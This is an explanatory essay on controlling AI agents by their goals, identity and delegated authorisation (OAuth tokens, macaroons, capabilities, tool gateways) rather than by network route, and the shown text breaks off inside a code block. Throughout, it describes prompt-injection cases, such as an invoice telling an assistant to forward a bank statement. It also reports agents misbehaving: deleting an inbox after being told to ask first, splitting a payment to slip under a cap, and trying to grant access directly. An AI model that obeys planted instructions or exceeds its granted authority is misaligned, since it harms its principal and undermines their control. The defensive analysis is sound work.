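# Governing AI agents through their goals, identity and authorisation instead of the network route

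## Where a control on an AI agent can sit

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as sending mail or buying goods, for a person or organisation, called its principal. Programmers set the steps of an ordinary program in advance, whereas an agent is given a goal and works out the steps as it runs. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Saadé (2026) point out that this puts human intent further from any specific action, and that accountability no longer rests on a single click.

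A control on an AI agent can be source-based or route-based. A source-based control attaches a rule to the agent's goal, identity or authorisation, so the rule applies whatever route the agent's messages take. A route-based control applies a rule to messages as they pass a particular point, such as a firewall, proxy, network gateway or platform.

### One email, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small firm uses a chat app on her phone to tell the assistant on her laptop to "send the reviewed quarterly report to our accountant". OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, works roughly this way. It runs on the user's own hardware and connects to WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, according to *Governing AI that actually listens* from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

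The errand begins with the instruction. A control at this point can authenticate the sender, which means confirming that the message comes from the owner. It also has her exact words, but they leave a lot out. *AgentTracer* (2026), a defence against hidden instructions in an agent's inputs, uses a nearly identical request as an example. That request mentions neither the preparation (finding and reading the report) nor the limits on recipient and content. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat a sentence like this as expressing a goal and giving a machine nothing to check. A machine can check a grant, which is the part of the principal's authority that she delegates to the agent, with its conditions. Here the grant might cover one email, with this file, to this address, today.

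Next the model makes a plan. It searches a folder, picks a file, looks up the accountant and drafts the email. A guard beside the model can compare each proposed step with the request, or pause and ask the owner for an approval, which is an explicit yes to one sensitive action or to a wider grant. No later control has as much context. The intermediate steps matter as well as the final email. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that an assistant preparing and delivering a report could process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. If the owner's assistant uses an online converter to turn the report into a PDF, the figures leave the laptop before the assistant drafts the email.

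Zhou and Zhang also separate evidence from authority. The agent may use an address book to determine which address belongs to the accountant, but a request inside the report to copy in someone else does not authorise it to add that recipient, however relevant the request looks. Attackers plant such requests, a technique known as prompt injection, and these can also mislead a guard that relies on a language model's judgement.

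To send anything, the agent must present a credential called an access token, which the mail service checks before it lets software act. Delegation is when the owner passes some of her authority to the agent, and authorisation is the decision whether a particular action falls within that authority. A token usually expresses the delegation coarsely, through a list of permitted operations called its scope. Google describes one Gmail scope as "Send email on your behalf", and no scope on its list specifies a recipient, an attachment or a task.

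A correct grant can therefore lose its conditions on the way to the mail service. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this properly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The service validates the credential without error and will just as readily deliver the summary to Bob. Their condition for avoiding this is

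α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, E the effects these let through, α a translation of those effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ everything the policy allows. Delivery to Bob lies outside ⟦P⟧ even though the token is valid. An implementation may be stricter than the policy, at some cost in useful work, but never looser.

The laptop now sends a network request. A firewall can read the destination, time and volume of data, and it can block the connection. But an email to the accountant and an email to a stranger both go to the same mail provider, so the firewall cannot tell them apart by destination. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read the recipient's address, but it has no record of whether the owner asked for the email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026)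 argues more generally that the network layer has no access to the agent's plan, principal or session state, and should carry out decisions that another component has already made.

The final point is the effect at the receiving service, where the provider checks the token and delivers the email. A check here is hard to get around because nothing leaves the owner's account without it. However, the provider often knows only the credential holder's identity, not the chain of people and programs behind the request. This is also the last chance to refuse, since withdrawing the agent's access later will not recall a report that the accountant or a stranger has already received. After that, only audit remains, which means reconstructing from stored records who asked for what, who authorised it and what happened.

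Surapani and colleagues use a worked example to show how a control's placement affects what it can do. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the text of one invitation tells it to email salary information to an outside address. A guard next to the model can read the proposed email but cannot trace it to the invitation unless something supplies that history. A wrapper around the email tool can enforce a ban on outside recipients, but this would also block a legitimate report to an outside accountant. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid token and an external address, so it must either refuse all outside mail or let this email through. Only a guard that covers the whole workflow and has a record of where each piece of text came from has enough information to decide correctly, but only a check at the service can stop a call that bypasses that guard.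 The paper reports no measurements for this example, but the trade-off seems right, since controls closer to the service have less context but more power to refuse a call.

### Three things called intent

Writers on agent security use the word "intent" for what the user meant, what the grant records and what the model is pursuing. These do not always coincide. Suppose the owner meant the version her business partner approved on Thursday, the grant covers "a reviewed quarterly report, to the accountant's address", and the model is pursuing delivery of a report. If the assistant sends last quarter's reviewed report, it stays within the grant but sends the wrong report. If the accountant's mailbox rejects the attachment and the assistant puts the file on a sharing site instead, it is still pursuing delivery, but outside the grant. A control that compares actions with the grant will allow the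 wrong report and block the upload, even if the owner would have welcomed the upload.

*Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from the research firm Forrester, describes a company that caps each payment at $1,000. An agent with a $5,000 payment to make sends five transfers, and all of them pass because the rule expresses the company's purpose badly. In another example, an agent told to find the cheapest compliant cloud provider starts giving weight to migration speed and recommends one that costs 40% more. The agent had permission for every step, but the model's own objective had drifted, so tightening the agent's permissions would not have helped.

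Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a control can only estimate what the user meant. A system can confirm afterwards whether an action stayed under budget or used permitted files, but not whether it did what the user wanted, because that is in the user's head and feedback partly reflects how things turned out. They accept the engineering of Verifiable Intent, a standard for agent purchases that Mastercard and Google released in 2026, but object to its name because the cryptography binds the amount, the merchant and the time window and leaves the open-ended part of the instruction unenforced. They propose that systems report a pass or fail on the rules and a separate score for intent that is explicitly uncertain.

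The argument is strongest for open-ended tasks. If an owner complains the next morning that the accountant got the wrong quarter's file, her complaint is fairly good evidence of what she meant, but it comes too late. An approval that shows her the file and the address before the agent sends anything would get the same evidence in time. Bhatia and Neuman's practical worry about approvals is that people who see too many of them stop reading.

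Keeping an agent within the authority it was granted can also leave the user worse off. In the paper's opening case, an assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A monitor correctly halts the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to accept the intrusion.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of intent, none of which requires knowing the user's mind: expressed intent (the words of the request), inferred intent (a program's reading of them) and authorised intent (as much of that reading as existing policy allows). The distinction is meant to catch actions that an agent's credentials permit but the request does not justify. For example, an agent may hold a valid token for both reading and exporting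 records, but a request for a summary does not justify an export. In this design, the request can only narrow the agent's standing permissions.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) derives trusted intent from the organisation, the agent's role and its developer. It leaves the user's intent out of the trusted specification because a user may be mistaken or malicious. By that definition, an agent can preserve intent by refusing its user. This makes sense for a bank's customer-service agent, but much less for an assistant on the user's own laptop, because there the user is the one with authority to delegate.

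All three senses differed in a case in February 2026. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, reported that Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, had OpenClaw agents running on a Mac mini, and that they deleted her inbox although she had told them to pause and ask first. The set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt* explains that the real inbox was much larger, so the software compressed older parts of the conversation to make room, including her instruction. Yue meant the agents to ask her first, the model was pursuing a clean inbox, and the access she had given it evidently allowed deletion. Her condition existed only as text in the model's working memory, where no outside check could enforce it. A read-only credential would have prevented the loss, but a firewall probably would not have, since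 the traffic was an ordinary exchange with a mail server.

### Source, route and receiving service

Most designs therefore rely instead on what a system can record and check. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (September 2026), Komaitis, an internet-policy specialist, and Chowdhury, who works on applied AI ethics, ask which agent is acting, on whose behalf, who authorised it, what exactly it may do and for how long. They also ask whether anyone can verify, constrain, audit and revoke those permissions. In their account, the human remains the principal while the software becomes the actor. They see current standards work on identity and delegation as the start of an "authority layer" for the internet.

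In the owner's errand, this assistant acts for her, with her authorisation, to send one file to one address, and its authority ends once it has done so. A firewall log contains almost none of that information. A general mail token shows whose account is in use and roughly what the software may do there. Surapani and colleagues separate the graph of authority (who holds it and who passed it to whom) from the layout of the network. A signed record can document the graph of authority, but a signature proves only that the holder of a key signed, not that a human intended the particular result.

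Changing the route distinguishes the two kinds of control. When a laptop moves from the office network to a phone hotspot, "This assistant may send this file to this address" still means the same thing, but "Block unknown destinations on the office network" stops applying. The rule about the file still needs something to enforce it, often the mail provider, which checks what the source has granted. The receiving service is therefore a third place for control, with its own rules. A commentary in the Harvard JOLT Digest suggests that delegation should govern on whose behalf an agent acts, and platform permission where it may act.

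Researchers' positions on where to put controls overlap. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, call the network the natural place to enforce security on agents, because an agent open to manipulation cannot reliably block its own leaks, since it would be policing itself. This is a good argument against leaving the decision to the model, but not against a limit that a mail provider checks, since the provider is also outside the agent. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues also concede that enforcement without context can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from oversharing with an approved one. Their own design puts a small companion program beside each agent to mediate its messages. The design also gives the agent, for each task, a revocable permission, effectively a grant, that specifies the destination, the type of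 data and the purpose. Zhu and Wang begin from the user's request but also use a gateway through which every call must pass.

Both designs assume that somebody runs the checkpoint. Tran and colleagues place the component that sets policy inside an enterprise. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), the US standards institute NIST proposed a project on identification, authorisation, delegation and logging for agents. It asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and prove its authority to perform them. NIST also started with enterprises, where control and visibility are greater, and left individuals' agents to possible later rounds. The owner with the laptop has no security department, and the limits on her assistant are the ones she sets herself or accepts from the software's defaults.

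## Network controls and access tokens before 2025

Both kinds of control are older than AI agents. Route-based control comes from network security, where organisations have placed firewalls at the edge of their networks since around 1990. Source-based control comes from research on time-sharing computers, which many people used at once and whose operating systems had to keep users out of each other's files.

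### What network inspection can read

Suppose the owner's assistant emails the quarterly report from an office with a firewall. The laptop opens a connection to the mail provider, and every packet begins with a header containing the laptop's address, the provider's address, a port number and the transport protocol. The firewall compares those fields with an ordered list of rules, typically applies the first one that matches, and forwards or drops the packet. Many firewalls also read the server's name, which programs have traditionally sent unencrypted at the start of a secure session. The laptop and the provider then agree on encryption keys, and the firewall can't read the content they exchange after that.

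A decrypting proxy gets around the encryption by impersonating the mail provider. The company first installs its own certificate authority on every laptop, so that they accept certificates the proxy creates. When the assistant connects, the proxy presents a certificate in the provider's name and decrypts the request. It can then read the operation, access token, recipient and attachment before sending the request on over a second encrypted connection. Inspection fails with programs that accept only the provider's genuine certificate, so administrators have to block those programs or exempt them.

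Data-loss filtering works on the decrypted text. The filter extracts the words from an attachment and looks for patterns such as card numbers, labels such as "confidential", or passages that match fingerprints of documents the company has registered. If it finds a match, it blocks the email or alerts someone. If the firm had registered the quarterly report, the filter would catch a copy sent to a stranger, but it would also catch the legitimate email to the accountant. A good summary would probably get through, because it shares little of the wording that a fingerprint matches. Akamai claims that most filters will miss a confidential document that an agent has summarised and pasted into an outside chat tool, which is plausible even though Akamai sells security products.

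Some data never crosses the office network. If the owner links her accounting service to her online file store, the two exchange files between data centres, and the files never pass through her equipment. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, who runs the governance company Roval, gives the example of an agent that runs as a scheduled function inside an online service. It has no network address of its own and appears in no inventory of machines. Baum says tools that monitor a proxy or firewall capture "quite a lot" but miss the agent's use of other tools and internal data.

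*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists further gaps. An agent's call to a language model looks like any other encrypted connection and often goes through a content-delivery network that unrelated services share. Network equipment cannot tell which program on the laptop opened the connection. Laptops away from the office escape inspection, and a model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic. A user can also change one setting to send the agent's model calls through a relay with a harmless-looking name.

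Canale and Soulis therefore tried detection on the laptop. On one Windows workstation they ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and repeated the set five times. Two rules that looked only at how processes and connections behaved flagged every "behavioural twin", meaning the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. Their own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. But when a provider shared a delivery network, the detector could attribute a connection only for the one to five minutes that the provider's name stayed in the laptop's cache of recent look-ups. It caught an intermittent agent in about one scan in three. The test is too small to rank detectors, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that finding an agent is hard even from inside the machine, and judging whether the agent has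 authority for what it does is much harder.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why a network cannot perform certain functions by itself. Its first example is sending a file from computer A to computer B undamaged. Computer A reads the file from disk, a program splits it into packets, the network carries them, and computer B reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. Errors can occur at any step. A perfectly reliable network removes only the errors in transit, so B must still read the finished file back from disk, compute a checksum and compare it with A's. Once the two computers do this, the network's reliability saves some retries but does not make the transfer more correct.

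"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT where packets carried a checksum on each hop between gateways. Programmers assumed this made transfers reliable, but the checksum did not protect data while a gateway copied it internally. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old listings.

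The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, notified senders when a message reached the destination machine, but this was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the machine had acted on the message. Authorisation seems to be another function of this kind. A network can confirm that an email went to the right provider over a sound connection, but only the owner and the programs at either end have the facts that determine whether she wanted it sent.

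Saltzer and colleagues still gave the network a role in security. A system may encrypt everything that leaves a machine so that a misbehaving user or program cannot deliberately send out readable data. They treat this as a separate requirement from checking a particular user's right to particular data, and think neither mechanism can fully replace the other. An agent that acts on a malicious instruction is a misbehaving program in this sense, so the argument supports some containment on the network route. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, counts firewalls among the developments that challenged the original argument, and makes trust a main criterion for deciding where a function belongs.

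Trust matters here because it is unclear which parties are the endpoints. They could be the assistant and the mail provider, in which case one endpoint, the assistant, can be manipulated. If they are instead the owner and the mail provider, the assistant is part of the route, and the provider needs something from the owner that the assistant cannot alter. Much of the later work on source-based control follows from this second reading.

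### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Work on network controls and access tokens built on two principles from the time-sharing era, both in circulation by 1975. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, and updates any stored result of a check when someone's authority changes.

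Agents make both harder to apply. Zhou and Zhang point out that the smallest set of privileges depends on the plan, and an agent can choose among plans that need different files and disclose different information. One action may also set off effects in several tools and services, each of which would need its own check. An email can sit in a queue while the owner withdraws her approval or the accountant changes address, so a check made at the time of the request may be out of date by delivery.

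*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic failure of least privilege, which happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, was in a directory called SYSX. Engineers wanted it to record usage statistics in a file there, (SYSX)STAT, so they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the billing records, (SYSX)BILL. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed (SYSX)BILL. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output because the compiler had permission to write there.

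Every obvious repair had a flaw. The compiler could reject files in other directories, but users had good reasons for putting output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files in that directory. Rejecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a way for the compiler to choose between its own authority and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files.

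Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both the engineers and the user. It was supposed to use the engineers' authority for statistics and the user's for debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied.

An assistant that holds its owner's full rights has the same fault. Suppose the owner asks it to summarise the week's invoices, and its token lets it read all her mail and files and send messages. One supplier's invoice contains a line telling the reader's software to forward the latest bank statement to an address "for verification". The supplier cannot open the statement or send mail from her account, but the assistant can do both. If the model follows the line, the supplier has named the file and the address, and the owner's token has provided the authority. The file store and the mail provider each receive a valid token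 and carry out the requests.

The agent's case is worse than the compiler's in one respect, because any sentence the model reads may determine the agent's next target. The model receives the owner's request and the supplier's invoice as a single stream of text, whereas the compiler accepted a file name from its user in one known place.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries the right to use it. The more common arrangement is an access list, which is kept with the object and records who may use it, so a program can name any file and the system looks up the program's rights. With capabilities, the engineers give the compiler one for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging file. A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, so typing the file's name does not give the compiler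 access. For the invoice task, the assistant would receive capabilities to read the week's invoices and to send messages to the owner. The supplier's text could mention the bank statement, but the assistant could not open it.

Capabilities do not determine which privileges a program should have. Tymshare's programmers knew in advance which files a compiler writes, while an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another folder. Capabilities also do not prevent an agent from misusing access that its task requires. An assistant that must read the bank statement and write to the accountant can still include more of the statement than it should in its message. Hardy's own system, KeyKOS, depended on a single operating system to guard every capability, and web services run by separate companies do not share one.

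### OAuth and macaroons

On the web, a user who wanted one service to fetch her data from another often had to give the first service her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The outside application had to store the password and could reach everything in the account, with no time limit. The user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. A break-in at any of these applications exposed the whole account.

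OAuth replaces the password with an access token. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site:

1. The printing service asks for access, preferably by sending her to an authorisation server that the photo site trusts.
2. She logs in there and approves, and the printing service receives a credential that represents her approval.
3. The printing service identifies itself to the authorisation server and exchanges that credential for an access token with a given scope and lifetime.
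4. It presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and releases the photos.

The printing service never handles her password, and she can cut it off without disturbing any other application.

Hardt's standard is a framework that does not define the token's format or how the authorisation server communicates with the photo site. Each provider defines its own scopes, which is how permissions as broad as "send email" arise. The assistant names the recipient separately, in plain text, and Hardy complained of this separation between naming a thing and having the right to it. A basic token also need not reveal that an agent is acting. On-behalf-of tokens later addressed this by naming both the user and the agent.

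An application that wants to pass on part of its access under OAuth generally has to ask the authorisation server for another token. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a credential that its holder can narrow alone. Security researchers call this attenuation: passing authority on in a form that can only be narrower than what the holder received. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a short code computed with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a value that nobody can produce without the key. For the owner's errand the codes might run

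σ₀ = HMAC(K, n)

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "recipient = accountant")

σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, "time < 18:00")

where K is a secret key that only the mail provider has and n is a random identifier. The provider issues the macaroon with code σ₀. To add a caveat, the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one and then discards it, so the finished macaroon contains n, the two caveats and σ₂. An assistant that receives it can add a third caveat in the same way. It cannot strip out the time limit, because that would take σ₁, and nobody can work back from σ₂ to σ₁. The provider starts from K, recomputes the chain, compares the result with σ₂ and checks that every caveat holds for the request.

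A caveat can also require proof from a third party. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a forum gives a user read access to one block of data at a storage service, on condition that a separate login service confirms he is "bob". The login service issues a second, short-lived macaroon as proof, and the user's software binds it to the first so that no one else can reuse it. The storage service needs no relationship with the login service and has no access to the user's name. For an agent, the condition could be its owner's approval on her phone.

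This depends on the owner or her software adding the caveats before the assistant receives the macaroon, since an assistant that also holds the original can still use its full permissions. The provider must also be able to check each caveat. It can easily check "recipient = accountant", but "the version my partner approved" would need a third party who can confirm it. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the secret key. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it within its caveats, and withdrawing one early requires short lifetimes, fresh proofs or a separate list of cancelled credentials.

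Macaroons did not replace OAuth. In a talk on combining the two, Madden (2024) showed how a caveat can shorten an ordinary token's life or reduce its scope, and gave the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

### The first proposals for AI agents

Neither OAuth nor macaroons were designed for software that chooses its own next step. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed three further measures for such software: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They mostly assumed that a company runs the agent for its users. Such a company can already read the agent's inputs and outputs, so it can attach an identifier to a request (an extra header might be enough), stop an agent that breaks a clear rule such as a spending cap, and keep records for investigators. It can also monitor agents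 without storing logs, which matters to business customers who want their data kept private.

Agents that people run themselves were harder to govern. Cloud computing companies could question anyone running agents on a large scale, but this would not cover someone running an agent on a laptop. Services could refuse requests that lack an identifier, though an agent might then operate the website as a human would. Chan and colleagues also warned that if useful services admitted only agents from certified companies, users would have to accept those companies' terms, including invasive logging. They suggested voluntary standards and open-source tools for adding identifiers, and called for more study before anyone adopted the measures.

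A second paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), described how the identifier would work. Each ID would refer to an instance, roughly one user's chat session, because two instances of the same system can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. Existing credentials do not distinguish between instances. A user account separates one user's activity from another's, and an API token usually identifies a user or device at a single service. An ID would also contain or link to information such as test results, past incidents, or the instance that created this one. To rely on an ID, a service would need protection against someone altering it in transit, forging one, or attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. The paper's recommendation was also modest. It proposed limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and services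 would stay open to agents without IDs.

Later work continued to support agent IDs, with somewhat fewer reservations. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compared IDs with the information investigators already had, and noted that an IP address may not reliably identify an agent instance and that thieves could steal IDs. By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) listed instance-level identifiers and logs of the full chain of execution as foundational controls. An identifier shows afterwards which agent acted, but it does not prevent an assistant from wrongly forwarding a bank statement.

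### Gateways for tool calls

In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which an agent asks a server what tools it offers and then calls one by name with stated arguments. An intermediary on the network route can parse such a call far more easily than it can interpret arbitrary web traffic, but ordinary gateways for web services do not take advantage of this. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) observes that products such as Kong and Envoy handle authentication, routing and rate limits, but do not account for how risky a tool is, what happened earlier in a conversation, or whether an action needs approval.

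Gateways built for agents can act at two points. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway can leave some out. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reads the agent's role from a signed token, looks up which categories of tool that role may use, and returns only those, so the list for an agent in a marketing role omits the payments tool. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway can check the arguments. In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu of the software company meshIQ describes a rule under which refunds below $100 go through and those above $100 wait for a person. A gateway could enforce such a rule by reading the amount and holding the refund before any money moves.

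Some designs check more than a single call. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where MCP defences are placed, describes MCIP-Guardian, which records each exchange as a flow of information (who sends whose data to whom, of what type and on what terms) and uses a safety model to judge whether a call suits its context. This could in principle catch the bank statement being sent to the supplier, but it again relies on a model's judgement. Policies on execution paths go further by constraining the whole sequence of an agent's steps.

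The best argument for a gateway is that it needs no cooperation from the agent. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), every tool call passes through one gateway, and a call that the gateway does not admit never reaches the service, whatever text a manipulated model produces. The gateway holds a signed record of what the session may do, narrows those permissions whenever one agent delegates to another, and does not act if it cannot write to its evidence store. The receiving service still runs its own checks. The gateway enforces rules on the network route but takes them from a grant, so the authority still comes from the source.

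Delay is a weak objection to checking tool calls with a proxy. The proxy in *SchemaCaps* (2026), which checks arguments and watches for updates that widen what a tool can do, adds 0.47 milliseconds to a call. Deciding whether to accept a changed tool takes longer, 22 milliseconds at the median and 10.5 seconds in the worst case, but the proxy does this only once for each change. *Prompts Don't Protect* also reports a delay that is negligible compared with the half-second to 30 seconds a language model typically needs, though it measured this on a single machine with no network in between. Neither result shows that a proxy's policy will block the right calls.

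More seriously, an agent's calls may not all pass through the network gateway. Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine and exchange messages with the agent through the operating system, so the gateway never receives those calls. The *SchemaCaps* proxy sits on that local link, but an agent that can run commands may be able to start the server without the proxy. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which about half the developers had at least one MCP server installed. Basu concedes that some agent frameworks offer no reliable point at which to intercept a call before it runs.

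A gateway can close off direct access by keeping the credentials itself. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary holds the mail token and the agent only submits requests, so an agent that bypasses the intermediary has no token to present to the mail provider. The owner must then trust whoever runs the intermediary with access to her mailbox. Birgisson and colleagues wrote in 2014 that macaroons would avoid both this need for trust and the delay that proxies add. The delay has since become trivial, but the need for trust is still significant.

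## Proofs of delegated authority, from 2025

The owner in the running example has to trust any intermediary that keeps her mail token. She doesn't need one if the assistant itself carries proof of what she authorised, in a form the mail provider can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposed that such a proof should let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific human user, and that the user has given it the permissions it needs for specific actions.

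The design puts this information in three signed tokens. It builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth through which a login service confirms a user's identity. An ID token describes the owner, as it does when she signs in to one site with an account from another. An agent-ID token describes the agent and may list its capabilities and limitations. The new part is a delegation token, signed by the owner, which sets out the limits on the agent's authority and when it ends. This token also refers to the other two, for example by a hash (a short fingerprint) of each, so nobody can attach her delegation to a different agent.

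South and colleagues also want an agent's credentials to show services what it cannot do. In their hypothetical example, an agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with credentials that don't list its limitations. The portal treats the agent as if it had a doctor's full abilities and gives it the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the text and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credentials had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

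The owner signs the delegation herself, so a service can verify that she agreed without relying on anyone else's statement. To do this, she needs a signing key and software that accurately shows her what she is signing. In most later designs, the authorisation server signs instead, after she logs in and clicks a button, so the proof is the server's statement that she agreed.

### Impersonation and delegation

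Many agents offer no proof of delegated authority, because they log in as the user. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes an agent that collects an online shopper's password and one-time code, so the shop sees an ordinary human login. If an order goes wrong, the logs attribute it to the customer. The article reports a product launch by Descope, which sells an alternative, but South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes the same gap in accountability. An agent that works a browser by clicking and typing is especially hard to distinguish from its user, and it bypasses the controls that services build into their programming interfaces.

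An agent that acts under its user's identity is impersonating the user, which brings back the password problems that OAuth was meant to solve. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the service can see both the agent and the user.

OAuth has been able to distinguish delegation from impersonation since 2020, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, published OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693). A program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the person whose authority it will use, and may add an actor token, which represents whoever will act. The server returns a new token. If that token identifies only the subject, its holder is impersonating that person. If it also has a field called "act" that identifies the actor, it records a delegation. The standard allows both, so a company can use token exchange throughout its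 systems and still have agents that are indistinguishable from their users.

### An on-behalf-of token, step by step

Token exchange starts from a token that some program already holds, and nothing in it requires anyone to show the user a consent screen. Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft from the software company WSO2, proposed in May 2025 to add that step. For the owner's errand it would work like this:

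1. The chat app opens her browser at the mail provider's authorisation server. The request identifies the app, the scopes it wants and, in a new field called "requested_agent", the assistant. It also includes the hash of a random secret that the app has just generated.
2. She logs in, and a consent screen shows her the app, the assistant and the scopes.
3. If she agrees, the server sends the app a code that works once and expires quickly. The server ties the code to her, the app and the assistant.
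4. The app passes the code to the assistant, which returns it to the server with the random secret and a token that proves the assistant's own identity.
5. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the value from the first step, so a stolen code is useless by itself. It also checks that this assistant is the one she approved.
6. The server issues an on-behalf-of token, which the assistant presents to the mail provider along with the email.

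Decoded, the token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "mail-login",
  "aud": "mail-provider",
  "sub": "owner-17",
  "azp": "chat-app",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-laptop" },
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "iat": 1796403600,
  "exp": 1796407200
}
```

The "sub" field (for subject) identifies the owner, and the "sub" inside "act" identifies the assistant. The "scope" field lists what the assistant may do. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 18:00 UTC on 4 December 2026, one hour after the issue time in "iat". The remaining fields identify the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it and the app that started the process. The mail provider verifies the server's signature and checks that the token is meant for it, has not expired and has a scope that includes sending mail. It can then log both the owner and the assistant.

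If a hidden instruction causes the assistant to email the report to a stranger at 17:30, the token passes all these checks, because it has the same broad scope as any other mail token. The log will correctly show that the assistant sent the email, which is an improvement on impersonation, where the log would name the user.

The draft also has some flaws. It promises explicit user consent, but its detailed rules say only that the server "may" display a consent screen. In the text, the agent collects the token, but in the diagram, the app does. The sample response returns a bearer token, which anyone who copies it can use.

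An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can make the grant more precise. The app asks for a structured permission, and the token carries it:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "email",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "accountant",
  "attachment_hash": "9f2c..."
}]
```

With this version, the mail provider could refuse to send the email to the stranger. The provider first has to define such a permission type and write code to enforce it, and the app has to know the recipient and the file before it requests permission.

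Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which an enterprise assistant, built to file access requests, tried to grant the access directly because a tester had mentioned a deadline. The columnist proposes settling the details of a request before authorising the agent to act. In a hypothetical example, an employee asks for access to a dashboard, and the agent finds the right one and shows her exactly what it will submit. Her confirmation creates a record of the agent, her account, the dashboard and the permission to submit one request. The confirmation must require something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap for riskier requests, because the record is worthless if the agent can approve its own request. This matters a good deal when an assistant controls its owner's browser, because the consent screen appears there too.

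### Passing part of a grant to another agent

Suppose the assistant leaves delivery to a separate mail agent. Let G₀ be everything the owner may do with her files and mail account, G₁ the assistant's grant and G₂ the mail agent's:

G₁ = {read the report, look up the accountant, send the report to the accountant}

G₂ = {send the report to the accountant}

G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀

Each grant is a subset of the one before, which is what attenuation means. A system can guarantee this by computing each new grant as an intersection. If an agent with grant Gᵢ passes on authority and the next agent requests the set R, the next agent receives

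Gᵢ₊₁ = Gᵢ ∩ R

If the mail agent also asks to read the owner's inbox, the intersection excludes that permission because the assistant never had it. The same applies to time, so the mail agent's grant may expire before 18:00 but not after.

South describes two ways to do this. With token exchange, the assistant asks the authorisation server for a narrower token for the mail agent. Its identity fields would be

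```
"sub": "owner-17",
"act": {
  "sub": "mail-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-laptop" }
}
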